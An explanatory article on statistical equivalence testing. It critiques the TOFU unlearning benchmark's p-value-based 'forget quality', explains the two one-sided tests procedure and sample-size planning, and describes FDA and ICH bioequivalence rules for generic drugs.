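# Testing whether a modified AI model matches the model it is meant to reproduce

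## What it means to claim that two models match

AI developers often modify a model after training and then describe the result by comparing it with another model. Three such claims are common. A developer who uses machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model, claims that the model now behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. A developer who compresses a model, for instance by storing its numerical weights with fewer bits, claims that the smaller version behaves like the original. A developer who updates a model claims that the new version is at least as safe as the last.

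Each claim compares a modified model with the reference model it is supposed to match. For compression and updates, the reference model exists, and a tester can run the two side by side. For unlearning, the reference is the model that a different training history would have produced. Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual gold standard as a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Such a model seldom exists outside experiments, because a developer who had it would not need unlearning.

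Matching a reference model is a stricter requirement than removing something. *Position* (2026), which criticizes researchers' loose use of the term "machine unlearning", illustrates this with capabilities. If the unlearned model still has a capability that the reference lacks, some influence of the forget set remains. But unlearning should not suppress a capability that the reference has, so a model that has lost one also fails to match.

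The evidence for all three claims tends to take the same form: somebody ran both models on a test and found no significant difference.

### What a significance test can and cannot report

Suppose a reference model would answer 75% of all questions of some kind correctly, and its compressed version would answer 70%. A tester who doesn't know these rates gives each model a separate random sample of these questions and compares the scores.

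An evaluator starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two models have exactly the same true accuracy. From the scores she computes a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, she rejects the null hypothesis and reports a significant difference.

She could report a difference between models that are equally accurate, which is a false alarm (a type I error), or fail to notice a real difference, which is a miss (a type II error). The threshold limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% but doesn't limit the chance of a miss. The power of a test is the probability that it reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. Here the positive conclusion is that the models differ, so power is one minus the probability of a miss.

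If two models' accuracies differ by five percentage points, a standard test with 100 questions per model has a power of about 12%, so about seven out of eight experiments will show no significant difference. With 20 questions per model, the power is about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. With 10,000, the test is practically certain to detect the difference.

### The fallacy of accepting the null

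Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" means accepting the null hypothesis merely because the data failed to refute it. Against this, the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* cites the statisticians Altman and Bland's maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "non-significant" results*, call this misreading one of the most widespread in the scientific literature. A nonsignificant result, they point out, can arise because there is no meaningful difference or because the sample was too small or too noisy to show one, and the p-value alone does not distinguish the two cases.

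Treating the lack of a significant difference as a match creates a bad incentive, because the fewer questions a test includes, the easier it is to claim a match. With only one question per model, no result can be significant, so any two models "match".

Very large tests have the opposite problem. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, note that with enough data a tester will eventually reject a null hypothesis of exact equality, since no model of a real process is exactly right. If the compressed model above scored 74.5% instead of 70%, few users would care about the remaining half-point difference from the original, but with a million questions per model that difference would almost certainly be statistically significant. Compression changes the weights, so the true accuracy is very unlikely to stay exactly the same. The null hypothesis is therefore almost certainly false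 before anyone collects data, and whether the tester rejects it depends largely on how many questions she uses.

The remedy is to swap the null and alternative hypotheses. Liu and Gandy write D for the distance between two distributions and θ for the equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as a match, which is declared before the test. The null hypothesis becomes D ≥ θ, and the alternative becomes D < θ, so rejecting the null hypothesis now provides evidence for a match. The 5% limit now applies to false equivalence, which means declaring a match when the true difference is at or beyond the margin. A small test no longer helps the developer, because sparse data can seldom rule out a large difference. The simplest test of this type is two one-sided tests (TOST).

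### A benchmark that rewarded a high p-value

Research on unlearning offers a well-documented case of the fallacy. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, January 2024) introduced a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, whose biographies GPT-4 had written as 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Two language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, were fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method then had to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors do not exist, a model could have learned about them only through fine-tuning. Producing the reference model also takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining pairs, called the retain set.

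Maini and colleagues compare the two models using the truth ratio. For each question in the forget set, they take five wrong answers and a paraphrase of the right one, and compute the probability the model assigns to each, adjusted for length. The truth ratio is the wrong answers' average probability divided by the paraphrase's. It is low if the model has learned the fact and tends to be higher otherwise.

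The forget set yields one list of truth ratios from the unlearned model and one from the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two lists. For every value x, one computes the share of each list that lies at or below x, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, which is between 0 and 1. The benchmark's "forget quality" is the p-value of this test. Maini and colleagues interpret high p-values, at which one cannot reject the null hypothesis of equal distributions, as a sign of strong forgetting. In their appendix, they describe forget quality as a measure of confidence that the distributions are the same. A p-value cannot measure that confidence, because it is calculated on the assumption that the distributions are the same.

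The appendix also gives the formula for the critical gap. With n answers from one model and m from the other, the test rejects at the 5% level when

gap > 1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m)),

where 1.358 is √(−ln(0.05/2)/2). For two samples of 40, the square root is √(80/1600) = 0.224, and the critical gap is 0.30. For two samples of 400 it is √(800/160,000) = 0.071, and the critical gap is 0.10. A gap of 0.2 therefore passes the first test and fails the second.

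*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, contains an approximation that makes the dependence plain: forget quality is about 2 × exp(−n × gap²), where n is the size of the forget set. For the three forget sets this gives:

| Forget set | Answers per model | Critical gap at 5% | Forget quality if the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
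| 10% | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

Maini and colleagues also tested the model fine-tuned on all the authors, with no unlearning, against the retrained model. On the 40 answers the p-value was 0.0005, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45. Since the critical gap is 0.30, an unlearning method can pass on the smallest forget set after reducing that gap by a third.

Maini and colleagues' own checks of the metric contain an odder result. They expected the base model, which had seen none of the fictitious authors, to be indistinguishable from a retrained model on the forget set. It passed on 40 answers, with a p-value of 0.165, but failed on 200 answers, with a p-value of 0.030. Those p-values correspond to gaps of 0.25 and 0.145, so the model passed with the larger gap and failed with the smaller one. Maini and colleagues nevertheless list both comparisons among those in which the test cannot distinguish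 the models.

The metric can still rank methods on a forget set of fixed size, because a higher p-value there always means a smaller gap. It becomes misleading when someone treats 0.05 as a pass mark or compares scores across forget sets. This hardly mattered in 2024, because none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 even on the 1% set, the lenient version of the test.

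The effect of sample size on scores matters more now that methods have improved. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports a forget quality of 0.77 for its method on the 1% forget set and 0.0014 on the 5% set. The gaps behind these scores are 0.15 and 0.19. Most of the contrast in scores comes from the 5% set having five times as many answers, so reading them as a success and a failure would exaggerate the difference.

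### Whether later work kept the measure

Forget quality mostly stayed in use, though the larger evaluation efforts gave it a smaller role. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a common software framework for three unlearning benchmarks including TOFU, lists forget quality among its metrics but leaves it out of both its ranking of unlearning methods and its study of 12 metrics. For that study, the researchers trained 30 models with the knowledge to be forgotten and 30 without it, then checked how well each metric separated the two groups. A slightly altered form of the truth ratio, the quantity that forget quality tests, scored highest at 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. So the truth ratio seems sound, and the weakness lies in turning it into a p-value.

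*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, rates its metrics by the same kind of separation score. *KUDA* (2026) evaluates on TOFU with an aggregate called forget efficacy instead of the p-value. These choices avoid the fallacy, but a score for how much knowledge remains also can't test for a match unless someone specifies how close to the reference is close enough.

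Other papers still use the p-value. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) takes a value of 0.05 or more to mean that the unlearned model "closely follows the retain-only model". *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) still reports forget quality for all three TOFU forget sets. *TULIP* (2026) applies the measure to another dataset, with a forget set of only 20 question-and-answer pairs. At that size, the critical gap is about 0.43.

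### Same weights, same distribution over models, same behavior

Even a test with the right hypotheses needs a target, and "the models match" can mean three different things.

The strictest meaning is that the two models have the same weights. Comparing the two weight files settles this without statistics. But this is the wrong standard for unlearning, because a retrained model would fail it. Two models trained on the retain set with different random seeds will have different weights, and Maini and colleagues remark that they may even assign different probabilities to the forget set. The order of the training data matters too. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each. The models diverged within a few steps. Comparing outputs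 can show that two models' weights differ but can't prove that they are the same, because a large model's weights can move in many directions with almost no effect on its predictions.

A second meaning accounts for the randomness of training, which produces a population of different models when repeated. The claim is then that repeated unlearning would produce the same population as repeated retraining, or nearly the same, where (ε, δ)-indistinguishability formalizes "nearly". Testing this directly takes many models of both kinds. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS involved more than 500 copies, which Maini and colleagues considered infeasible for large language models. They offered forget quality as a tractable approximation. But comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model still samples only one model from each population,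 even if the comparison uses 400 questions instead of 40.

The third meaning is that the two models behave alike on stated inputs. Yu and colleagues count two models as matching if the squared distance between their predictions, averaged over a test set, is at most some ε. This is the only one of the three meanings that a test of the outputs of a single pair of models can establish. A tester can draw inputs at random from a described source, run both models on them and bound the difference for that source.

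How useful such a result is depends on what a person needs from the model. The method of Turani and colleagues leaves every weight of the original model unchanged and steers its internal activations whenever a question resembles the forgotten material. They state openly that the forgotten content stays in the parameters. Similar behavior may be enough for someone who uses the model only through a hosted service, but it does not help a person who wants their data removed from the model file.

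A claim that two models match should state the measured quantity, or endpoint, as well as the inputs. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) unlearned the 1% forget set with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. Forget quality improved markedly, though not to a passing level, while the model still reproduced forgotten answers word for word. Forget quality dropped sharply when they kept the same questions and the same two models but scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases that TOFU prescribes.

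Maini and colleagues describe the opposite failure. A model that produces gibberish may assign similarly tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers, which gives it the truth ratios of a model that never learned the facts. They rely on a separate score for general usefulness to catch such models, so a pass on forget quality alone was never meant to support the claim that two models match.

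## The two one-sided tests procedure

The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, applies the reversed null hypothesis to a single endpoint, such as accuracy on one kind of question. The tester starts by assuming that the models differ by at least the margin, so a developer who claims a match must provide evidence for it.

*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987), the standard account, asks how to establish that two formulations of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent on average. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, stressed that failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that the products have not yet been shown to be equivalent, not that they differ. A further study might still show equivalence.

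### Two hypotheses and two tests

Let Δ be the true difference in accuracy, modified model minus reference model, and let m be the margin. The models can fail to match in two ways, so the null hypothesis has two parts:

- H₁: Δ ≤ −m (the modified model is worse by at least the margin)
- H₂: Δ ≥ m (the modified model is better by at least the margin)

The second part matters for unlearning, where a score above the retrained model's on questions about the forget set suggests leftover knowledge.

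Let d be the observed difference and SE its standard error, which measures how much d would typically vary from one random sample of questions to another. The two test statistics are

z₁ = (d + m) / SE and z₂ = (m − d) / SE.

The tester rejects H₁ if z₁ is at least 1.645, and H₂ if z₂ is at least 1.645, because a standard normal variable exceeds that value 5% of the time. For small samples she replaces 1.645 with the slightly larger value from the t distribution. As *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out, each test is then an ordinary t-test against a value other than zero. She declares a match only if she rejects both hypotheses, so the procedure's p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

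Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points, the observed difference is 0.4 and the standard error is 0.6. Then z₁ is 2.4/0.6 = 4.0 and z₂ is 1.6/0.6 = 2.67, with p-values of 0.00003 and 0.004. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the tester declares a match and reports the larger one, 0.004, as the overall p-value.

The two limits need not lie at equal distances from "no difference". Drug regulators, for example, accept ratios between 80% and 125%.

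### Why neither test needs a stricter threshold

TOST needs no correction for running two tests, although running several tests normally calls for stricter thresholds because each test adds another chance of a false positive. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes many procedures that keep the chance of any false positive small. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, would lower the threshold for each of two tests from 5% to 2.5%.

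To see why, suppose the modified model is better by the margin or more, so that H₂ is true. To declare a match, a tester must reject both H₁ and H₂. She will wrongly reject H₂ at most 5% of the time, and having to reject H₁ as well can only make the mistake rarer. The same reasoning applies if the modified model is worse by the margin or more. Since H₁ and H₂ cannot both be true, the probability of false equivalence never exceeds 5%.

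Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is true if either part is true (the union), and the tester rejects it only if both tests reject (the intersection). Roger Berger, who developed the general theory, contrasts it with the union-intersection method in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014). With that method, a single rejection is enough to reject the overall null hypothesis, so running each test at 5% gives an overall error rate above 5%. For example, if a developer ran 20 independent tests at 5% and announced an improvement when any of them succeeded, the chance of announcing one when nothing had improved would be 64%.

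### The interval rule

The condition z₁ ≥ 1.645 is the same as d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m, and z₂ ≥ 1.645 is the same as d + 1.645 × SE ≤ m. The values d ± 1.645 × SE are the ends of the 90% confidence interval for the difference. A tester can therefore skip the two statistics and check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −m and m.

A 90% interval goes with a 5% error because only misses in one direction can produce a false match. The interval misses the true difference 10% of the time, half the time by lying too low and half by lying too high. If the true difference is exactly m, an interval that lies too high is entirely beyond the margin, so only one that lies too low can produce a false match, and that happens 5% of the time. A tester who uses a 95% interval is running each test at 2.5%, which is safe but makes a match harder to show.

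In the table below, the margin is 2 points and the observed difference is 0.4 points, and only the standard error varies. The question counts apply when both models answer about 75% correctly and each gets its own random sample of questions.

| Standard error | Questions per model | 90% interval | p-value for "no difference" | p-value for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,700 | −2.1 to 2.9 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
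| 0.6 | 10,400 | −0.6 to 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 0.15 | 167,000 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.008 | below 0.0001 |

With a standard error of 1.5, the tester finds neither a significant difference nor equivalence. A developer who relied on the lack of a significant difference would report a match, although the data are compatible with a difference of nearly 3 points. This test could not have shown equivalence with any scores, because the interval is 4.9 points wide and the equivalence range is only 4 points wide.

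With a standard error of 0.15, the difference is significant but the models are still equivalent, because the modified model's accuracy almost certainly differs from the reference's, but by well under 2 points. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which a larger sample turns an inconclusive result into one like this. One group carries heavy boxes, and the researchers want to show that this did not change people's mood by half a scale point or more. The observed difference is −0.32. With 15 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages and spread, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. The researchers can now reject both a difference of zero (p = 0.003) and a difference of half a point or more (p = 0.048).

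The interval also yields the smallest margin at which the data would have shown a match, which is |d| + 1.645 × SE. For the three rows of the table that is 2.9, 1.4 and 0.65 points. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should report such a number instead of a verdict at a fixed margin, because fixed margins are hard to justify and an upper bound on the difference is more useful to people who must act on the result. One of the main objections they describe, from a 2003 paper by Ng, is that an identical repeat of the experiment would support the same margin only half the time. They reply that the bound still holds with 95% probability, which is the guarantee a decision maker needs. They acknowledge that regulators still require a margin fixed in advance. A developer can easily report both the smallest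 margin and the verdict at a fixed one, and a reader who thinks 2 points too generous could then check whether the data would have shown a match at a stricter margin.

### How much data a match requires

A tester should know before she starts how likely a truly matching model is to pass. Suppose the true difference is zero. The model passes if d lies within m − 1.645 × SE of zero on either side. Dividing by SE turns d into a standard normal variable, which must then lie within m/SE − 1.645 of zero. If Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable falls below x, the power is

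power = 2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1,

or zero if m/SE is below 1.645. For a margin of 2 and a standard error of 0.6, this gives 2Φ(1.69) − 1, or 91%.

To find the sample size, let β be the acceptable probability that a truly equal model fails to pass. Setting the power to 1 − β and solving gives

m/SE = 1.645 + z(1 − β/2),

where z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The β is halved because an equal model can fail on either side, by looking too good or too bad, and each accounts for half of the failures. If each model answers n questions of its own and s² is the variance of the score on a single question, then SE = √(2s²/n), and so

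n = 2s² × (1.645 + z(1 − β/2))² / m².

For models that are right 75% of the time, s² is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. With a margin of 0.02 and 80% power, z(0.90) is 1.282 and n is about 8,000 questions per model. For 90% power, n is about 10,100. Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples both sample sizes. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

Textbook formulas for detecting a difference use z(1 − β). Using that term here would be a mistake, because it would give 5,800 questions and the true power would be 60% instead of 80%.

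These formulas treat the standard error as known, which is harmless with thousands of questions but can be inaccurate with small samples. Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud (2014), in *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies*, note that most bioequivalence studies of drugs have fewer than 60 subjects, and they replace the usual approximations with an exact calculation. Testers of AI models face the same problem when they compare only a handful of training runs.

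A true difference of exactly zero is also the most favorable case. If the true difference is Δ, the power becomes

Φ((m − Δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((m + Δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1.

As Δ approaches the margin, the first term dominates, and the required sample grows with 1/(m − Δ)². For a 2-point margin and 80% power, with the same variance as before:

| True difference (points) | Questions per model |
|---|---|
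| 0 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,500 |
| 1.0 | 23,200 |
| 1.5 | 92,700 |
| 1.8 | 580,000 |

If the true difference is 2 points, the chance of passing stays at 5% however many questions the tester asks, so no sample is large enough. A developer who expects compression to lower the score by half a point should therefore plan for 10,500 questions rather than 8,000. If the expected loss is 1.5 points, improving the model may well take less work than testing it.

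### Schuirmann's case against the older practice

An obvious way to repair the ordinary significance test without reversing the hypotheses is to accept "no significant difference" only from a strong test, since a weak one tends to give that result even when a real difference exists. Drug companies did this for years. They tested for a difference at the 5% level and, if they found none, estimated the test's power to detect a difference as large as the margin. If that estimate was at least 80%, they declared the products equivalent. Schuirmann called this the power approach.

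His main objection is that it penalizes precision. In a study with a margin of 20 units and 10 degrees of freedom (about 12 subjects), an observed difference of 10 with a standard error of 6 is not significant and the estimated power is above 80%, so the product passes. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant and the product fails, even though the evidence that the true difference is below 20 is much better. Under TOST, the product fails in the first case, where the upper end of the 90% interval is 20.9, and passes in the second, where it is 13.6.

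The model with a standard error of 0.15 in the table of intervals would also fail under the power approach. Its accuracy is within 0.65 points of the reference's, but 167,000 questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.4. Schuirmann gives a similar case in which the margin is eight times the standard error. Products that differ by 60% of the margin almost never pass under the power approach, but they pass TOST more than nine times in ten.

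The power approach also fails to control the probability of falsely declaring equivalence. Many of its users assumed this probability was 5%, the level of their significance test, and others thought it was 20%, which is one minus the required power. Schuirmann calculated the maximum as 6.0% with 10 degrees of freedom, 9.6% with 40 and 11.9% with 100, and found that it approaches 20% as studies get larger. The actual probability depends on the unknown variability of the measurements, so nobody can say what it is for a given study.

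Schuirmann found that the power approach can pass more of the truly equivalent products than TOST. With 40 degrees of freedom and a margin of about three standard errors, it does so for products whose difference is a sizeable fraction of the margin. But under these conditions the power approach's error rate reaches 9.6%. When he set TOST's error rate to 9.5%, TOST did at least as well over the whole range.

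### Whether the procedure is too cautious

Critics of TOST usually complain that it misses too many real matches. Liu and Gandy repeat this complaint and attribute the low power to the use of two separate hypotheses. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) explains how this happens. Suppose the modified model is truly better by the full margin, but by chance the observed difference is very low. The tester wrongly rejects H₂. But if the interval is wide, its lower end may fall below −m, so she fails to reject H₁ and does not declare a match. She reaches the right conclusion by accident, and such cases keep the test's actual error rate below the permitted 5%.

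*Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) gives a formula for what remains. When the true difference equals the margin, the probability of false equivalence is

0.05 − Φ(1.645 − 2m/SE),

provided that this is positive. The subtracted term is the probability of the lucky accident.

How much power does this waste? Romano (2005), in *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses*, derived the most powerful test possible when the observed difference is normally distributed with a known standard error. The tester declares a match if |d| is below a cutoff C, and chooses C so that the probability of false equivalence at the margin is exactly 5%. This cutoff is always somewhat larger than the m − 1.645 × SE of TOST. For a margin of 2 points, the two tests compare as follows:

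| Standard error | False equivalence at the margin, TOST | Power at zero difference, TOST | Power at zero difference, optimal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.0% | 91% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 4.1% | 28% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 0.4% | 2% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The complaint is correct for imprecise tests. At a standard error of 1.2, a model with exactly the reference's accuracy passes TOST only 2% of the time, compared with about 20% for the optimal test. But even 20% power is too low to plan a study around. In a study large enough to give TOST 80% power, its false-positive rate at the margin is only about a thousandth of a percentage point below the allowed 5%. This is consistent with Romano's theory, which shows that TOST is asymptotically optimal if the margin stays fixed as the data grow, and inefficient only if the margin shrinks along with the standard error.

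The loss matters more when the tester cannot collect more data, for example because the forget set contains only 40 questions. Some newer methods recover part of it. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) adapts Romano's test to clinical trials, where researchers must estimate the standard error. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) keeps the two one-sided tests but raises their nominal level until the actual error rate reaches 5%. For the second row of the table, each test would run at about 5.8%. The adjustment helps more when a claim covers several endpoints, because the power of TOST then falls quickly.

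Hauck and Anderson proposed an early alternative to TOST that has more power when data are imprecise, but Schuirmann identified a drawback. The test's p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. If those are 0.44 and 0.40, the data support neither half of the claim, yet the test's p-value is 0.04 and the result counts as equivalence. With noisy enough data, this happens even for some observed differences larger than the margin. Schuirmann thought that an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

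Romano's optimal test keeps its error rate at 5%, but it has the same defect in extreme cases. With a standard error of 40 points, its cutoff is about 2.5 points, so a tester could observe a difference larger than the 2-point margin and still declare a match. That cannot happen under TOST, which is simpler and is the safer default for a developer's claim about its own model.

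## How drug regulators decide that two products are equivalent

Manufacturers of generic drugs must show that their product is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the body absorbs the drug from both at about the same rate and to about the same extent. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended the two one-sided tests procedure for these studies, and manufacturers still use it.

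Under US law, a generic drug qualifies if the rate and extent of its absorption "do not show a significant difference" from those of the original. This wording is close to the fallacy of accepting the null. Used as a statistical test, it would favor small studies, which are more likely to miss a real difference. In practice, the FDA sets numerical limits and requires the applicant to prove that the difference lies within them.

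Most of the current rules are in two documents. *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) covers ordinary tablets and capsules. It was written by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common guidelines for drug regulators in many countries. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) covers US applications to sell generics, known as ANDAs.

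### Two numbers from a blood curve

A volunteer swallows a tablet, and the study staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples over the following hours or days. The drug's concentration rises as the gut absorbs it and falls as the body clears it. The applicant computes two endpoints from the curve of concentration over time. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and the highest concentration (Cmax) reflects how fast the drug enters the blood. A generic that dissolves too quickly could have the right AUC but too high a Cmax.

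Staff take samples often around the expected peak so they don't miss it. They continue until the measured area under the curve is at least 80% of what it would be if they followed the curve forever. If a drug has to act quickly, the applicant adds another endpoint, such as the area up to a stated early time.

The generic must pass on every endpoint, so the analysis needs no correction for multiple tests, as with the two one-sided tests in TOST. A pill that combines two drugs must pass for both drugs.

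### Each subject takes both products

In the standard crossover design, every subject takes both products on separate occasions, in random order. A washout period of at least five half-lives separates the doses, which leaves about 3% of the first dose in the body. If the drug concentration in a subject's blood at the start of the second period exceeds 5% of that period's peak, the applicant excludes that period's data.

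The advantage of the crossover comes from the way AUC depends on the person. For many drugs,

AUC = F × D / CL,

where F is the fraction of the drug absorbed, D is the dose and CL is the person's clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug. Clearance varies widely between people. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, ln F + ln D − ln CL. Subtracting one product's log AUC from the other's, for the same person and the same dose, then removes both D and CL and leaves only the difference in ln F, which is what the study is about. Clearance also varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, and this within-subject variation remains as noise.

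Suppose within-subject variation is 25% but total variation, including differences between people, is 50%. A crossover study with 24 subjects then gives the same standard error as a study of nearly 180 people who each take only one product.

Regulators also choose conditions that make differences easier to detect, because an insensitive study could make two different products look alike whichever hypotheses it tested. ICH recommends healthy volunteers, whose results vary less, and single doses, which are the most sensitive way to detect differences in absorption. Subjects usually fast, because differences between products tend to be clearer without food. For formulations with a higher risk of reacting differently to food, a fasting study cannot predict the result after eating, so the applicant must also test them with a high-fat meal of 900 to 1,000 kilocalories.

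### The limits of 80 and 125%

The applicant calculates a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's geometric mean to the original's. The generic passes if the whole interval lies between 80.00% and 125.00%.

These limits are symmetric on the log scale, where they lie at −0.223 and +0.223. If a generic delivers 80% as much drug as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic, so the result is the same whichever product is the reference. The FDA's advisers recommended in 1991 that studies compare ratios rather than differences. The range rests on clinical judgment. A product outside it should not reach the market, according to the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022 draft, finalized in May 2026).

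The limits apply to the confidence interval, so a product whose average falls near either limit will almost always fail. People sometimes miss this and conclude that a generic may deliver 20% less drug than the original.

### One study, step by step

Take a crossover study with 24 subjects and a within-subject variation of 25%. On the log scale, that variation corresponds to a standard deviation of √ln(1 + 0.25²) = 0.246. If n subjects split evenly between the two orders, the standard error of the log ratio is

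SE = 0.246 × √(2/n) = 0.246 × √(2/24) = 0.071.

With 22 degrees of freedom, the critical value from the t distribution is 1.717, rather than the normal distribution's 1.645. The interval therefore extends 1.717 × 0.071 = 0.122 on either side of the observed log ratio. On the original scale, its limits are the observed ratio divided and multiplied by e^0.122, or 1.13.

| Observed ratio | 90% interval | Result |
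|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 88.5 to 113.0% | passes |
| 0.95 | 84.1 to 107.3% | passes |
| 0.90 | 79.7 to 101.7% | fails |

To pass this study, a generic needs an observed ratio between about 0.904 and 1.106. If its true ratio is 0.95, it has a 74% chance of passing on one endpoint. With 28 subjects, the chance would be just over 80%, the minimum power the FDA recommended in the 2022 draft.

The failure at 0.90 is narrow. With two more subjects and the same observed ratio and variation, the lower limit would have been 80.1%. An applicant who could add two subjects after seeing the results would have a strong reason to do so.

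### Rules that bind the applicant in advance

ICH lets an applicant add subjects only if the protocol provides for it and nobody yet knows the laboratory results. The FDA's 2022 draft guidance also permits designs with a planned interim look at the data, if the applicant's method keeps the false-positive rate at 5%. At least 12 subjects must supply usable data.

The applicant specifies the statistical model in the protocol, and ICH does not accept adjustments prompted by the data. Decisions about which subjects to exclude come before the laboratory analyzes the blood. An extreme value stays in the analysis unless staff recorded a protocol violation when it happened, such as a subject not swallowing the tablet. If the subject takes both products again and the result is more ordinary, that does not justify deleting the first result. A lower confidence limit of 79.99% fails because the minimum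 is 80.00%.

Applicants must also report to the FDA every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including pilot studies and failures, and should explain the failures. Without this rule, a manufacturer could repeat a study until its product passed. A product exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing a single study, but up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

### Limits that depend on the drug

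The standard limits suit most drugs, but the FDA loosens them for some and tightens them for others. The formulas below come from the 2022 draft. *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA moved the detailed rules for highly variable drugs and for drugs with a narrow safe range from the companion guidance on ANDAs into the final version.

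Some drugs give very different blood levels when the same person takes the same product twice. The FDA calls a drug highly variable if this within-subject variation is 30% or more. At 50%, a standard crossover study would need 98 subjects for 80% power at a true ratio of 0.95, compared with 28 at a variation of 25%. The FDA therefore lets the limits widen with the original's own variability. Subjects take the original at least twice, which gives an estimate of its within-subject standard deviation on the log scale, σ. If σ is at least 0.294, the applicant may show that

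(log difference in means)² / σ² < (ln 1.25 / 0.25)².

This amounts to limits of e^(±0.893σ):

| Within-subject variation of the original | σ | Implied limits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.246 | 80 to 125% (no scaling) |
| 30% | 0.294 | 77 to 130% |
| 40% | 0.385 | 71 to 141% |
| 50% | 0.472 | 66 to 152% |

A patient who takes a highly variable original already experiences large swings from dose to dose, so a moderate shift in the average matters less. But scaling can make the test easier to pass with noisy data, because anything that inflates the estimate of σ widens the limits. At the 30% threshold, the upper limit also jumps from 125% to 130%. To guard against this, the FDA still requires the observed ratio to lie between 80 and 125%, and the applicant has to make sure that extreme values have not inflated the estimate of σ.

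Other drugs have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that a small change in blood concentration can cause treatment to fail or put a patient's life at risk. For these drugs, the FDA uses the same kind of scaling to tighten the limits. If the constants 1.25 and 0.25 in the formula are replaced with 1/0.9 and 0.10, for instance, an original with a σ of 0.10 gets limits of 90 to 111%. The generic must also pass the ordinary 80 to 125% test, so scaling cannot loosen the standard. Subjects take each product twice, and the applicant must show that the generic's within-subject standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's, because a generic with the right average could still give a patient too much one week and too little the next.

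### Comparing spread as well as averages

Population bioequivalence combines the comparison of averages and variability in one criterion. The FDA uses it mainly for certain laboratory tests. Its guidance for budesonide inhalation suspension, a drug that acts in the lungs, recommends three laboratory studies, and the 2022 draft refers to budesonide as an example of the method. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the log measurements, with T for the generic (the test product) and R for the reference. The applicant must show, with 95% confidence, that

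[(μT − μR)² + σT² − σR²] / max(σR², 0.01) < 2.089.

The test compares the typical gap between a generic unit and a reference unit with the typical gap between two reference units. Without the 0.01 in the denominator, an exceptionally uniform reference could make the test impossible to pass. The limit of 2.089 is ((ln 1.11)² + 0.01)/0.01, which allows for a difference in means of about 11% plus some extra variance.

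Suppose the reference has a standard deviation of 0.10. A generic with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.20 scores (0.04 − 0.01)/0.01 = 3.0, which is over the limit. Comparing averages would not detect this difference. If the generic's standard deviation were 0.15, it would score 1.25, which is acceptable.

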